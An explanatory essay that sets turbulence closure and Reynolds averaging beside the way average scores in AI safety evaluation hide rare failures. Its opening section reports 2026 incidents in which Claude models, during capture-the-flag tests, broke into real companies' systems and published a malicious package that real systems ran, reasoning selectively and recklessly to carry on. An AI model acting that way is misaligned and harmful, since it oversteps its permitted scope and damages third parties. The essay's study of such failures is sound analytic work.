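# The turbulence closure problem and average scores in AI safety evaluation

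## Averages, tails and how AI outputs are tested

Turbulence is the irregular motion of a fluid in which eddies of many sizes form, mix and break up, as in the wake of a ship. Engineers usually average the equations of motion and solve for the mean flow rather than compute every eddy, but the averaged equations contain terms that the mean flow does not determine. Fluid dynamicists call this the closure problem. Organisations that test artificial intelligence for safety also use averages. They collect a model's outputs, score each one and report the mean, which can be excellent even when a few of the outputs did serious harm.

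### The Anthropic incidents of 2026

On July 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 evaluation runs, each of which was one complete attempt by a model at one task. Six runs included a break-in, and four of those hit the same organisation, making three incidents in total.

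The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides secret information on another machine and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company of the same name online, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application before it recognised the company as real and stopped. None of the models had to defeat a barrier to get online, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction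 on this point.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about 0.004 percent, or one in 23,501. If a tester gives each run a 1 for staying out of real systems and a 0 otherwise, the average is 0.99996, which rounds to a perfect score. If the tester instead scores the share of runs that capture the flag, which is what the exercise is built to measure, turning all six runs from failures into successes would raise that share by 0.004 percentage points. Neither figure would give anyone a reason to read the transcripts, and nobody read them for some time. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic began its review in July, after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

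The 0.004 percent figure is not the chance that Claude will attack somebody in ordinary use, because the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic ships with its products, and the 141,006 runs were only those in which the company thought internet access was possible. The six runs also provide fewer than six independent pieces of evidence, since four of them repeated the same task.

The count has also changed. In a revised assessment published in September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems. That made seven runs in all. The original search had missed the set of transcripts containing the seventh, so adding it to the six and dividing by 141,006 would give a meaningless rate. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, found the same four incidents, and found no others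 of similar or worse severity. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The comparison is rough, because a transcript is not always a whole run, but it shows how strongly a failure rate depends on what the tester puts in the denominator. (A separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing is in none of these counts.)

In July, Anthropic had judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it still named the misconfiguration as the proximate cause, but added two faults in the models' behaviour, which were biased reasoning (reading evidence selectively in favour of carrying on) and recklessness (a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task). Part of the evidence came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies labelled 79 percent as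 likely to come from real systems, whereas in the original run the model had clearly done so in its written reasoning for about 1 percent of its actions.

Anthropic also rebuilt the situation as a simulation in which the exercise could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs. The company warns against taking that figure at face value, because the program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in practice. Still, a model can take harmful actions this often on one kind of task and have a tiny rate of them over a large, mixed pool of tasks. A tester who saw only the pooled rate could not tell that such a task existed.

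### From a prompt to a reported rate

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model receives a prompt, such as a question or a set of instructions, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. The same prompt can therefore lead to different outputs, and one early draw can change the rest of the text.

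Temperature is a setting that controls how random the draws are. The software divides every score by the temperature T before it computes the probabilities, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). For example, a harmful request might have only two possible next tokens, one that opens a refusal and has a score of 2, and one that opens a compliant answer and has a score of 0. The refusal token then has a probability of 88 percent at a temperature of 1, 98 percent at 0.5 and 73 percent at 2. At temperature 0, the software takes the highest-scoring token each time. Testers can also fix the random seed, a number that starts the random-number generator, to reproduce a series of draws.

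Some recent models no longer let users set the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that the model ignores, and a user's table in the OpenAI forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* indicates that OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't allow such settings either. Testers can still repeat a prompt and see how much these models' outputs vary.

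Repeated sampling can change how an event is interpreted. The internal research model in the 2026 incidents stopped its attack once it recognised a real company, and in July Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign. For the September assessment, Anthropic returned the model to that point in the transcript and sampled new continuations of up to ten actions. The model backed off in only 5.5 percent of them, so the original good outcome may have been luck.

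A person, a fixed rule or another language model then judges the output and gives it a score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a benchmark as datasets combined with a metric that aggregates performance into a single score.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, carried out every step of this on four small open models. Each model received 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, with five random seeds per temperature, which gave 20 outputs per prompt and 70,080 outputs across the four models. A language model acting as judge labelled each output as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. It labelled 83.1 percent of the outputs from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as refusals, 10.9 percent as partial compliance and 5.9 percent as full compliance.

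To get a failure rate from such labels, a tester scores each failure as 1 and everything else as 0, then takes the average. The result depends on what counts as a failure. Llama's rate is 5.9 percent if only full compliance counts and 16.8 percent if partial compliance counts too. The result also depends on the judge. A different judging model classified 79.3 percent of Llama's responses as refusals. For the two models that both judges labelled, the judges agreed 89.1 percent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A disagreement of this size matters little when a model fails one time in six, but when a failure occurs once in 20,000 runs, a judge's errors could easily outnumber the real cases.

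Larsen's data also show variation between outputs for the same prompt, which an overall rate does not show. Llama's 20 outputs all received the same label for 68 percent of the prompts and mixed labels for the other 32 percent. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. With the second judge, the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1 percent at temperature 0 to 23.6 percent at temperature 1. The changes at temperature 0 probably reflect rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge. The models were small by current standards, with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest systems.

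### Mean, variance, moment and tail

The mean of a quantity is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. Testers cannot observe the mean directly, so they estimate it by computing a sample mean from a finite number of outputs.

The variance measures spread as the mean squared distance between a quantity and its mean. The mean and the variance are both moments, which are means of powers or products of random quantities. The mean is the first moment and the mean of the square is the second. The variance equals the second moment minus the square of the first. Moments of products matter in fluid dynamics because the averaged product of velocity fluctuations, called the Reynolds stress, appears in the equations for the mean flow.

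Variance also determines the typical error of a sample mean, which for n independent runs is the square root of (variance / n). If models had captured the flag in half of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, a figure chosen only for illustration, each run's score of 0 or 1 would have a variance of 0.25, and the typical error of the average would be about 0.13 percentage points. That is about 30 times the largest shift that the six runs could have caused, so a tester comparing this average with an earlier one could not have distinguished that shift from noise.

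The tail of a distribution is its rare, extreme part. Suppose one system causes a dollar of damage on every run, and another causes none in 9,999 runs out of 10,000 and $10,000 in the remaining one. Both have a mean of one dollar per run, but the variance is 0 for the first and 9,999 for the second. Anyone deciding whether to put one of them in charge of something important would want to know which is which.

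How much a tail matters depends partly on how often a model is used. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out that when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviours will occur. At that rate, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance would occur daily. They also argue that current safety evaluations concentrate on which inputs produce harmful outputs and ignore that one input can produce many different outputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a related problem in training, where developers typically train models to do well on average, which can leave the probability of a very harmful event largely uncontrolled.

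### The average of a function and the function of an average

The average of a squared quantity generally differs from the square of its average, which matters for both subjects. Suppose the wind blows at 2 metres per second half of the time and at 8 the other half. The drag on an object in the wind is roughly proportional to the square of the speed, so an engineer who wants the average drag needs the average of 4 and 64, which is 34. Squaring the average speed of 5 gives 25, which underestimates the drag.

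The gap of 9 is the variance of the speed, since both values lie 3 away from the mean. There would be no gap if the function were linear, because doubling 2 and 8 and then averaging gives 10, and so does doubling 5. If a function's graph curves upward, the average of the function is at least as large as the function of the average. This result is called Jensen's inequality, and it is reversed for a graph that curves downward.

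The average speed of a wind does not determine the average of its squared speed. A steady wind of 5 metres per second has the same mean speed as one that spends equal time at 0 and 10, but the average square is 25 for the first and 50 for the second. Somebody who knows only the mean has to measure the spread, or assume something about it, to find the average square. Turbulence researchers have this problem because the equations of fluid motion contain products of velocities. According to *Turbulence Modeling in the Age of Data* (2018), the information lost in averaging those equations is "fundamentally irrecoverable", however sophisticated the turbulence model.

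That raises the question of whether averaging scores in AI safety evaluation destroys information about rare failures and, if it does, whether this is the same loss that occurs in turbulence or only resembles it. *Stochasticity and probabilistic trajectory scoring are essential for data-driven closures* (2026) gives some reason to take the idea of a shared structure seriously. It describes closure as a problem that arises whenever a simplified model has to account for the influence of details it does not represent, and calls it "ubiquitous across science and engineering". However, its test case is a turbulent flow, and a test score is not obviously a simplified model of anything that evolves. The comparison between turbulence closure and AI evaluation is an analysis, not an established theory, so each premise has to be checked separately.

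## How Reynolds averaging creates the closure problem

The closure problem already appears in an equation with one unknown. Suppose that a quantity x falls at a rate equal to its own square:

dx/dt = −x²

An ensemble is a collection of copies of a system that start from different values. Suppose every copy of x starts at 1 in a uniform ensemble, while half start at 0 and half at 2 in a split ensemble. Both ensembles have a mean of 1. Each copy falls at a rate of x², so the mean of the uniform ensemble initially falls at a rate of 1. In the split ensemble, the copies at 0 stay there and the copies at 2 initially fall at a rate of 4, so the mean falls at a rate of 2. The two means remain different afterwards. A copy that starts at x₀ has the value x₀/(1 + x₀t) at time t, so at time 1 the mean is 1/2 in the uniform ensemble and 1/3 in the split one. The initial mean alone is therefore not enough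 to predict the later mean.

Averaging both sides of the equation, with angle brackets for the mean, gives

d⟨x⟩/dt = −⟨x²⟩

The mean's rate of change depends on the second moment, which starts at 1 in the uniform ensemble and at 2 in the split one. It is easy to derive an equation for the second moment as well, because x² changes at a rate of 2x times dx/dt:

d⟨x²⟩/dt = −2⟨x³⟩

This equation contains the third moment, which the second moment does not determine. If 80 percent of the copies start at 0.5 and 20 percent at 3, the mean is 1 and the second moment is 2, just as in the split ensemble. But the third moment is 5.5 instead of 4, so the second moment falls at a rate of 11 instead of 8. The equation for the third moment contains the fourth, and so on.

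The squared term causes the closure problem. For the linear equation dx/dt = −x, averaging gives d⟨x⟩/dt = −⟨x⟩, so the mean determines its own future however widely the copies are spread. Computing every copy separately and averaging at the end also avoids the problem, which arises when people try to predict averages from other averages.

### Reynolds's averaged equations

Engineers try to do this with turbulent flows because following every eddy takes so much computation. *Deep Learning-based Algebraic Reynolds Stress Closures for RANS Simulations of Turbulent Flows* (Dehtyriov, MacArt and Sirignano, 2026) reports that, for typical engineering systems, solving time-averaged equations takes ten orders of magnitude less computation than a full simulation.

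The averaged equations come from Osborne Reynolds's *On the Dynamical Theory of Incompressible Viscous Fluids* (1895). Reynolds, a professor of engineering in Manchester, had found in 1883 that water in a pipe switches from smooth to eddying motion when what is now called the Reynolds number (density times speed times pipe diameter, divided by viscosity) passes about 2,000. He wrote the 1895 paper to explain this threshold. Launder (2015), in *First steps in modelling turbulence and its origins*, recounts that its two referees accepted it grudgingly and that one, George Stokes, called it "very obscure". Reynolds used the averaged equations only as a step towards an energy budget, in which the mean flow supplies energy to the eddies and viscosity turns that energy into heat. From this he derived a minimum Reynolds number of 517 for turbulent flow between parallel plates. Engineers later took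 the averaged equations as their starting point.

The derivation begins with the Navier-Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to a fluid. Let u, v and w be the velocities in the x, y and z directions, p the pressure, ρ the density and ν the viscosity divided by the density. For a fluid of constant density, the equation for motion in the x direction is

∂u/∂t + ∂(uu)/∂x + ∂(uv)/∂y + ∂(uw)/∂z = −(1/ρ) ∂p/∂x + ν∇²u

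where ∂/∂x means the rate of change along x, and ∇²u is the sum of the second derivatives of u in the three directions. The products on the left describe how the moving fluid carries its own momentum from place to place. There are similar equations for v and w, and a fourth equation expresses the conservation of mass:

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y + ∂w/∂z = 0

The next step, now called Reynolds decomposition, splits every quantity into a mean and a fluctuation, so that u = U + u′, v = V + v′, w = W + w′ and p = P + p′.

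The third step is to average the equations, using a few rules. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Averaging and differentiation can happen in either order. The average of a fluctuation is zero, and so is the average of a mean multiplied by a fluctuation. Reynolds averaged over a small region of space. He found that the rules then hold exactly only for a few simple mean flows, and approximately when the mean varies slowly across the region. Engineers today more often average over time or over an imagined ensemble of repetitions of the same flow.

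Under these rules, a term with a single flow quantity simply loses its fluctuation, so that ∂u/∂t becomes ∂U/∂t. The products behave differently:

⟨uv⟩ = ⟨(U + u′)(V + v′)⟩ = UV + U⟨v′⟩ + V⟨u′⟩ + ⟨u′v′⟩ = UV + ⟨u′v′⟩

The two middle terms are zero, but the average product of the fluctuations remains. The averaged equation for the x direction is therefore

∂U/∂t + ∂(UU)/∂x + ∂(UV)/∂y + ∂(UW)/∂z = −(1/ρ) ∂P/∂x + ν∇²U − [∂⟨u′u′⟩/∂x + ∂⟨u′v′⟩/∂y + ∂⟨u′w′⟩/∂z]

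It has the same form as the original except for the bracket at the end, which contains the Reynolds stresses.

Flow along a wall shows why the average product of two fluctuations need not be zero. The fluid moves faster the further it is from the wall. An eddy that pushes fluid away from the wall (positive v′) brings slow fluid into a faster region (negative u′), and an eddy that pushes fluid towards the wall does the opposite. Suppose u′ is −1 and v′ is +1 half the time, and the signs are reversed the other half. Each fluctuation averages to zero, but their product is always −1. The eddies carry momentum towards the wall, which affects the mean flow in the same way as extra friction between layers of fluid.

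Before averaging, there are four equations in the four unknowns u, v, w and p. Averaging leaves four equations, but they now contain the four means U, V, W and P and nine averaged products of two fluctuations. Only six of these products are distinct, because ⟨u′v′⟩ equals ⟨v′u′⟩ and likewise for the other pairs, so the four equations contain ten unknowns.

### An endless chain of moments

An obvious remedy is to derive six more equations, one for each distinct Reynolds stress. Subtracting the averaged equation from the original gives an equation for each fluctuation. To get the equation for ⟨u′v′⟩, one multiplies the equation for u′ by v′ and the equation for v′ by u′, adds them and takes the average. Girimaji (2023), in *Turbulence Closure modeling with machine learning approaches*, sets out the structure that all six equations share:

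rate of change of a Reynolds stress = production + pressure-strain correlation − dissipation + transport

The rate of change is measured by an observer moving with the mean flow. Production is the effect of the mean flow's velocity gradients on the stresses. It consists of Reynolds stresses multiplied by those gradients, so it adds no new unknowns. The pressure-strain correlation describes how pressure fluctuations move energy between the three directions, and dissipation is the loss to viscosity. Both are further averages that the equations don't determine. Transport is the spreading of the stresses from place to place, partly by eddies, and it contains triple correlations such as ⟨u′u′v′⟩. These appear because the equation for each fluctuation already contains products of two fluctuations, and the derivation multiplies it by a third.

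The six new equations therefore introduce ten distinct triple correlations, as well as the pressure and dissipation terms. Equations for the triple correlations would contain 15 distinct fourth-order correlations, so the gap between unknowns and equations grows with every step. *Two-point Turbulence Closures in Physical Space* (Zambrano and Duraisamy, 2025) gives the second- and third-moment equations for velocities at separate points in the fluid, and each contains the moment one order higher.

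The chain never ends, for the same reason as in the equation dx/dt = −x². A product of n velocities changes when any of its factors changes, and each factor's rate of change contains a product of two velocities, so the product's rate of change contains products of n + 1 velocities, whatever n is. Such chains also occur outside fluid dynamics, including in systems that change in discrete jumps. Zambrano and Duraisamy mention a partial exception, in which a flow distorts the turbulence too quickly for the eddies to interact. The quadratic terms then have little effect, the equations are nearly linear, and in some special cases the closure problem disappears.

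Unlike the equation for x, the Navier-Stokes equations include pressure, which at any point depends on velocities throughout the flow. Girimaji regards this dependence, rather than the products of velocities, as the main reason the equations are so hard to analyse. Because of it, the averages at one point do not determine the pressure-strain correlation there.

### The main closure models

To get equations that a computer can solve, modellers end the chain of equations early and write the undetermined averages as functions of the ones they keep. Choosing a closure model usually means deciding how many averages to keep and what to assume about the rest. Some researchers instead compute the velocity's whole probability distribution, which avoids part of the problem.

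The oldest approach treats eddies as if they mixed momentum in the way that molecules do. For flow along a wall, it sets

−⟨u′v′⟩ = νₜ ∂U/∂y

where νₜ is the eddy viscosity. Unlike ordinary viscosity, it is a property of the flow and not of the fluid, so the modeller has to supply it. The general version, the Boussinesq assumption, gives all six stresses in terms of νₜ, the mean velocity gradients and the turbulent kinetic energy k, which is half the sum of ⟨u′u′⟩, ⟨v′v′⟩ and ⟨w′w′⟩. It assumes that the stresses line up with the local stretching and shearing of the mean flow, with the same proportionality in every direction.

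In 1925, the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl proposed calculating the eddy viscosity as ℓ² times the size of ∂U/∂y. The mixing length ℓ is roughly the distance an eddy carries fluid before that fluid blends with its surroundings. The modeller sets ℓ from the geometry, such as the distance to the wall. Launder notes that engineers still use this method for relatively simple flows near surfaces. It is of little use in a complicated flow where nobody knows what ℓ should be.

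Two-equation models replace the prescribed length with two quantities that the computer calculates at every point. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov suggested this in 1942, but nobody could test it properly until digital computers became available, and such models spread from the late 1960s. In the k-ω model, for example, ω is a rate that describes how quickly the turbulence loses its energy, and the eddy viscosity is k/ω. The equation for k has the form

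rate of change of k = production − β\*kω + diffusion

with β\* equal to about 0.09. The equation for ω is similar but has less basis in theory. The model has five coefficients, and its users assume that values fitted to simple flows will also suit complicated ones. They also assume that two numbers are enough to describe the turbulence at each point, and they keep the assumption that stress follows the local mean flow.

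That last assumption fails badly in some flows. In a straight duct with a square cross-section, turbulence produces a weak circulation across the duct as well as the flow along it. Dehtyriov and colleagues point out that the Boussinesq assumption makes this circulation zero. The assumption also gives poor predictions where a flow separates from a surface, as it may behind a hill. Girimaji traces much of the trouble to large, organised eddies, which depend on the shape of the surroundings and stir the fluid instead of spreading momentum evenly. A single set of coefficients is unlikely to suit all of these eddies.

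Reynolds stress models drop the eddy viscosity and solve the six stress equations, together with an equation for the size or timescale of the eddies. The physicist Julius Rotta developed this approach in 1951. Production needs no assumption in these models, so they represent the mean flow's effect on each stress exactly. The modeller still has to express the pressure-strain correlation, the dissipation and the triple correlations in terms of quantities that the model calculates. Launder describes this approach as the most elaborate that specialists generally consider worth following. Algebraic stress models reduce the computation by assuming that the turbulence adjusts to the local mean flow much faster than the mean flow changes. Most derivatives of the stresses then drop out, leaving algebraic equations.

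Large eddy simulation reduces the closure problem by averaging less. It computes the large eddies directly and uses a closure model only for those too small for the grid. Small eddies vary less from one flow to another than large ones do, so a simple model can be good enough, but the simulation takes far more computation than a Reynolds-averaged one.

### A closure that described no possible flow

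Keeping more moments does not guarantee a better result. In 1941, the Soviet scientist Mikhail Millionshchikov proposed keeping the equations for the second and third moments, and assuming that the fourth moments relate to the second as they do in a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. For any four velocity fluctuations a, b, c and d, the assumption is

⟨abcd⟩ = ⟨ab⟩⟨cd⟩ + ⟨ac⟩⟨bd⟩ + ⟨ad⟩⟨bc⟩

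This is the quasi-normal approximation. It is "quasi" normal because the third moments, which are zero for normally distributed fluctuations, can still grow as the flow develops. They must grow because they describe how energy passes between eddies of different sizes.

The energy spectrum, which gives the average kinetic energy in eddies of each size, provides a simple check on such a closure. It is calculated from squared velocities, so it cannot be negative. Eyink and Frisch (2010), in *Robert H. Kraichnan*, credit Kraichnan with being the first to notice that the quasi-normal approximation might violate basic inequalities of probability. In 1963, Yoshimitsu Ogura tested this in *A consequence of the zero-fourth-cumulant approximation in the decay of isotropic turbulence* by solving the closed equations numerically for four initial Reynolds numbers. The calculations produced negative energies,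 as Frederiksen, Kitsios and O'Kane (2024) recount in *Statistical Dynamics and Subgrid Modelling of Turbulence*. No collection of flows could have such averages. Specialists call a closure realizable if at least one probability distribution has the moments it predicts, so the quasi-normal approximation is not realizable.

The equation dx/dt = −x² can go wrong in much the same way. Suppose that 80 percent of the copies start at 0 and 20 percent at 5, which gives a mean m of 1 and a variance v of 4. No copy can ever fall below 0. A modeller who does not know the third moment might borrow its value from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, which is m³ + 3mv. The closed equations are then

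dm/dt = −(m² + v) and dv/dt = −4mv

In their solution, the mean reaches 0 at time 1/3 and is negative after that, whereas the true mean at time 1/3 is 0.375. The numbers being averaged are never negative, so their mean can't be negative either. The solution fails even though the initial mean and variance were exact and the guess about the third moment was a natural one.

In 1970, the mathematician Steven Orszag modified the turbulence closure by adding a damping term that limits the growth of the third moments and by simplifying how they depend on the past. These changes keep the energies positive in turbulence with the same statistics at every point and in every direction. However, the method has an adjustable constant, and Zambrano and Duraisamy acknowledge that the simplification "lacks fundamental justification". Frederiksen and colleagues add that negative values can return when the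 turbulence interacts with changing waves.

In 1959, Kraichnan had proposed a different closure, which turned out to be the exact solution of an altered set of fluid equations with random coefficients. Its averages therefore always belong to a possible distribution, but that distribution can still be the wrong one. At high Reynolds numbers, the closure gave an energy spectrum proportional to the −3/2 power of the wavenumber (which is inversely related to eddy size), whereas Kolmogorov's theory gives a power of −5/3.

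### Machine-learned closures in 2026

Full simulations provide the exact Reynolds stresses for some flows, so researchers have tried to train neural networks to predict them. In 2023, Girimaji judged the results mixed at best and progress much slower than first projected. The main difficulty is making a closure work on flows unlike those in its training data. *Scientific machine learning for closure models in multiscale problems*, a 2024 review, also lists this as a major open issue, and *Progressive Mixture-of-Experts with autoencoder routing for continual RANS turbulence modelling* (2026) still describes it as a significant challenge. The 2026 paper adds that a universal, simple and local model may be hard to achieve.

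Part of the difficulty is that developers usually train these networks on accurate mean flows from full simulations. In use, a network receives the approximate flow that the averaged equations have produced so far, and its own errors change that flow further. Dehtyriov and colleagues dealt with this by training their network while it was connected to the equations. Their network adjusts seven coefficients in an algebraic stress model rather than predicting the stresses directly, and the physics built into the model determines the rest.

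On the square duct, this halved the average normalised squared velocity error on test cases, from 0.00738 to 0.00356. When the researchers trained the same network separately from the equations, the calculation gave no solution. On flow over a series of hills, a version trained only on ducts had an error 4.6 times lower than that of the classical model. None of the six other machine-learning methods compared improved on the classical model for both kinds of flow. However, ducts and hills are standard test cases, much simpler than the flow around an aircraft.

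Language models have also begun to design closures. In *Gradient-aware AI agents for autonomous turbulence model discovery via differentiable CFD* (2026), Liu, Fan and colleagues built a system in which AI agents propose a formula or a neural network, write the code for it and run it inside a flow simulation. The simulation also calculates how the error changes with each parameter, and the agents use these gradients to train the closure and revise their next proposal. Because turbulence is chaotic, the gradients can grow exponentially over a long run, so the system computes them only over the last part of each run. In tests on two-dimensional turbulence and three-dimensional channel flow, the agents found closures that brought the simulations closer to the reference statistics. These closures represent only the eddies that the simulation cannot resolve, which is easier than representing all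 of them. *Automated Discovery of Physically Interpretable Subgrid Length Scales for Detached Eddy Simulation* (2026) describes a similar effort for a method that combines large eddy simulation with Reynolds averaging.

Until recently, learned closures were hard to compare because each group tested its own on different flows. *The Closure Challenge* (McConkey, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared benchmark to solve this. Entrants predict the mean velocity in eight flows that they may not use for training: four over hills, three through ducts and one over a hump on a wall. For each flow, the organisers average the size of the velocity error over all evaluation points and divide the result by the average speed. The final score is the mean of these eight values.

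In March 2026 there were three entries, with scores of 0.0595, 0.0624 and 0.0779, so the best was wrong by about 6 percent of the average speed. The two leading groups build on methods that search for explicit formulas. The ranking reflects more than the choice of method, because entrants choose their own training data, and the third group submitted an existing model without adapting it to the challenge's data. The score is a mean, so an entry could score well and still be badly wrong in a small part of one flow.

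## What an average flow leaves out

An entry with a perfect score of zero in the Closure Challenge would give the exact mean velocity at every evaluation point in all eight flows, but engineers could not use those velocities to work out how strong the gusts are there. This loss is separate from the closure problem, because the mean flow leaves out gusts even when the closure model is perfect.

A perfect model would also supply the Reynolds stresses, and with them the variance of the velocity, but the variance doesn't determine the extremes either. If the velocity at some point has a normal distribution, it is at least ten standard deviations from its mean about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ of the time, which in practice means never (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance). An engineer who knows only the mean and the variance can conclude only that this happens at most 1 percent of the time.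 This limit comes from Chebyshev's inequality, and some distributions reach it.

### Intermittency

The most extreme behaviour occurs in the smallest eddies, where most of the dissipation takes place. The dissipation rate is proportional to the viscosity and to the squares of the velocity gradients, so it is highest where the velocity changes sharply over a short distance. In 1941, Kolmogorov proposed that at high Reynolds numbers the statistics of these eddies depend only on the viscosity and the mean dissipation rate. This works well for second moments such as the energy spectrum, but it fails for the rare high values of dissipation. It implies that dissipation divided by its mean has the same distribution in every strongly turbulent flow, whereas the rare high values rise further above the mean as the Reynolds number increases. They also come in short, localised bursts, and fluid dynamicists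 call this behaviour intermittency.

Buaria, Pumir and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme velocity gradients in turbulent flows*, measured how extreme dissipation grows with the Reynolds number. They ran four full simulations with Taylor-scale Reynolds numbers from 140 to 650. This version of the number is based on a length between those of the largest and smallest eddies, and it grows roughly as the square root of the ordinary Reynolds number. Ordinary events, with dissipation up to about seven times the mean, were almost equally common in all four simulations. The most extreme dissipation, relative to the mean, grew as roughly the 1.55 power of the Taylor-scale number, or about elevenfold over that range.

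The pattern also appears outside idealised simulations. In *Universality of extreme events in turbulent flows*, Buaria and Pumir (2024) compared simulations of turbulence in a box and in a channel with laboratory measurements. For each flow, they divided the fourth moment of a velocity gradient by the square of its second moment. This ratio is 3 for a normal distribution and constant under Kolmogorov's 1941 theory. They found that it grew as the 0.387 power of the Taylor-scale number, while the equivalent ratio for the sixth moment grew as the 1.14 power. Doubling the Taylor-scale number raises the first ratio by about 31 percent and more than doubles the second, because higher moments give more weight to the tail. The exponents were the same in every flow, but the comparison covers only regions far from walls, where the mean velocity hardly varies.

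Elsinga, Ishihara and Hunt (2020), in *Extreme dissipation and intermittency in turbulence at very high Reynolds numbers*, found that peak dissipation grew more slowly, as the 1.3 power, for Taylor-scale numbers between 400 and 1,100. They suggest the difference comes from how each group defined an extreme. They attribute the growth to thin layers of strong shear that separate large regions of smoother flow. As the Reynolds number rises, the layers fill less of the volume but add the same amount to the total dissipation, so the dissipation inside them becomes more intense. With the constants they chose, the layers fill about 9 percent of the volume at a Taylor-scale number of 1,100 and account for about 39 percent of the dissipation.

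In this model the exponent keeps rising, because new layers form inside the old ones. At a Taylor-scale number of 100,000, which some atmospheric flows reach, the predicted peaks are about three times higher than those extrapolated from the simulations. Nobody can run a full simulation at that level, so only measurements in the atmosphere or in space could test the prediction.

The size of the largest bursts is less certain than their growth. Two conference abstracts describe simulations with the same grid size and a Taylor-scale Reynolds number of about 1,300. *Turbulence at high resolution* reports dissipation of more than 10,000 times the mean, and *Extreme events and small-scale structure in computational turbulence* reports 100,000 times. Buaria and colleagues warn that several earlier simulations used time steps that were too long, which produced spuriously large gradients, so these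 figures may be too high.

Too coarse a grid has the opposite effect. *Extreme Events and Extreme Computing in Turbulence* (Yeung, Ravikumar and Sreenivasan, 2021), a set of conference slides, gives the mean square of the dissipation divided by the square of its mean. At a Taylor-scale number of 1,000, this ratio was 4.95 on the coarsest grid and 5.38 on the finest. On the finest grids, it rose from 4.07 at a Taylor-scale number of 390 to 6.14 at 1,300. With a ratio of 6.14, dissipation can exceed 1,000 times its mean in at most about six millionths of the flow, but the ratio doesn't show whether it ever does.

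Laboratory measurements confirm that violent bursts occur. *Finding a reconnection in a vortex-haystack* (Harikrishnan, Musci and colleagues, 2026) tracked the flow in a large tank stirred by rotating impellers and recorded events thousands of times stronger than the mean at an ordinary Reynolds number of 156,719. The ten strongest lasted roughly 0.08 seconds, about 2.5 times the characteristic timescale of the smallest eddies. The study measured the energy passing to eddies below a chosen size, not the heat that viscosity produces, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from the simulations.

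Rare bursts can also affect the rest of the flow. According to ICTS, a research institute in India, small disturbances in a turbulent flow grow at a rate that depends on rare, intense velocity gradients rather than the flow's average properties. Earlier theories therefore underestimated how chaotic strong turbulence is.

### Harm that depends on the peaks

Whether the missing extremes matter depends on how harm increases with the quantity in question. A toxic gas is a simple example. Safety engineers often describe a short exposure by its toxic load, which for a steady concentration C over a time t is

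toxic load = Cⁿ × t

The exponent n depends on the gas. British safety regulators use 4 for hydrogen sulphide and 2 for chlorine, so doubling the concentration of chlorine has the same effect as quadrupling the exposure time.

Suppose a leak exposes somebody to a steady concentration of 1 unit for ten minutes. If n is 2, the toxic load is 1² × 10 = 10. If the gas instead arrives at 10 units for one minute and the air is clean for the other nine, the mean concentration is still 1, but the load is 10² × 1 = 100, ten times as high. With an exponent of 4, it would be a thousand times as high. In general, if gas is present for a fraction f of the time at 1/f times the mean concentration, the load is (1/f)ⁿ⁻¹ times that of a steady exposure with the same mean, so bursts make no difference when n is 1.

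Real exposures are less clear-cut, because bursts much shorter than a breath partly blend together in the lungs. The exponents also come largely from animal experiments at steady concentrations, so applying them to a fluctuating cloud is an extrapolation.

Flammability depends on a threshold rather than a power law. Methane burns in air at concentrations of about 5 to 15 percent by volume. If a point has 8 percent methane for a quarter of the time and none otherwise, the mean is 2 percent, well below the lower limit, yet a spark there has a one in four chance of meeting a flammable mixture. The mean can also overstate the danger. A point that spends equal time in clean air and in 20 percent methane has a mean of 10 percent, in the middle of the flammable range, but the gas is too rich to burn whenever it is present. In a real cloud, the edges of the pockets would pass through the flammable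 range. Ignition in one pocket may not spread to the rest of the cloud, but engineers often allow for pockets by drawing the hazard boundary where the mean is half the lower limit.

### Computing more than the mean

One alternative is to compute the whole probability density, a curve whose area over any range of values is the probability that the quantity lies in that range. The equation dx/dt = −x² shows the advantage. If f(x, t) is the density of the copies at time t, then

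∂f/∂t = ∂(x²f)/∂x

This equation has only one unknown, f, so it needs no closure model. The square adds no second unknown because each copy's rate of change depends only on its own value, and the density shows how common each value is.

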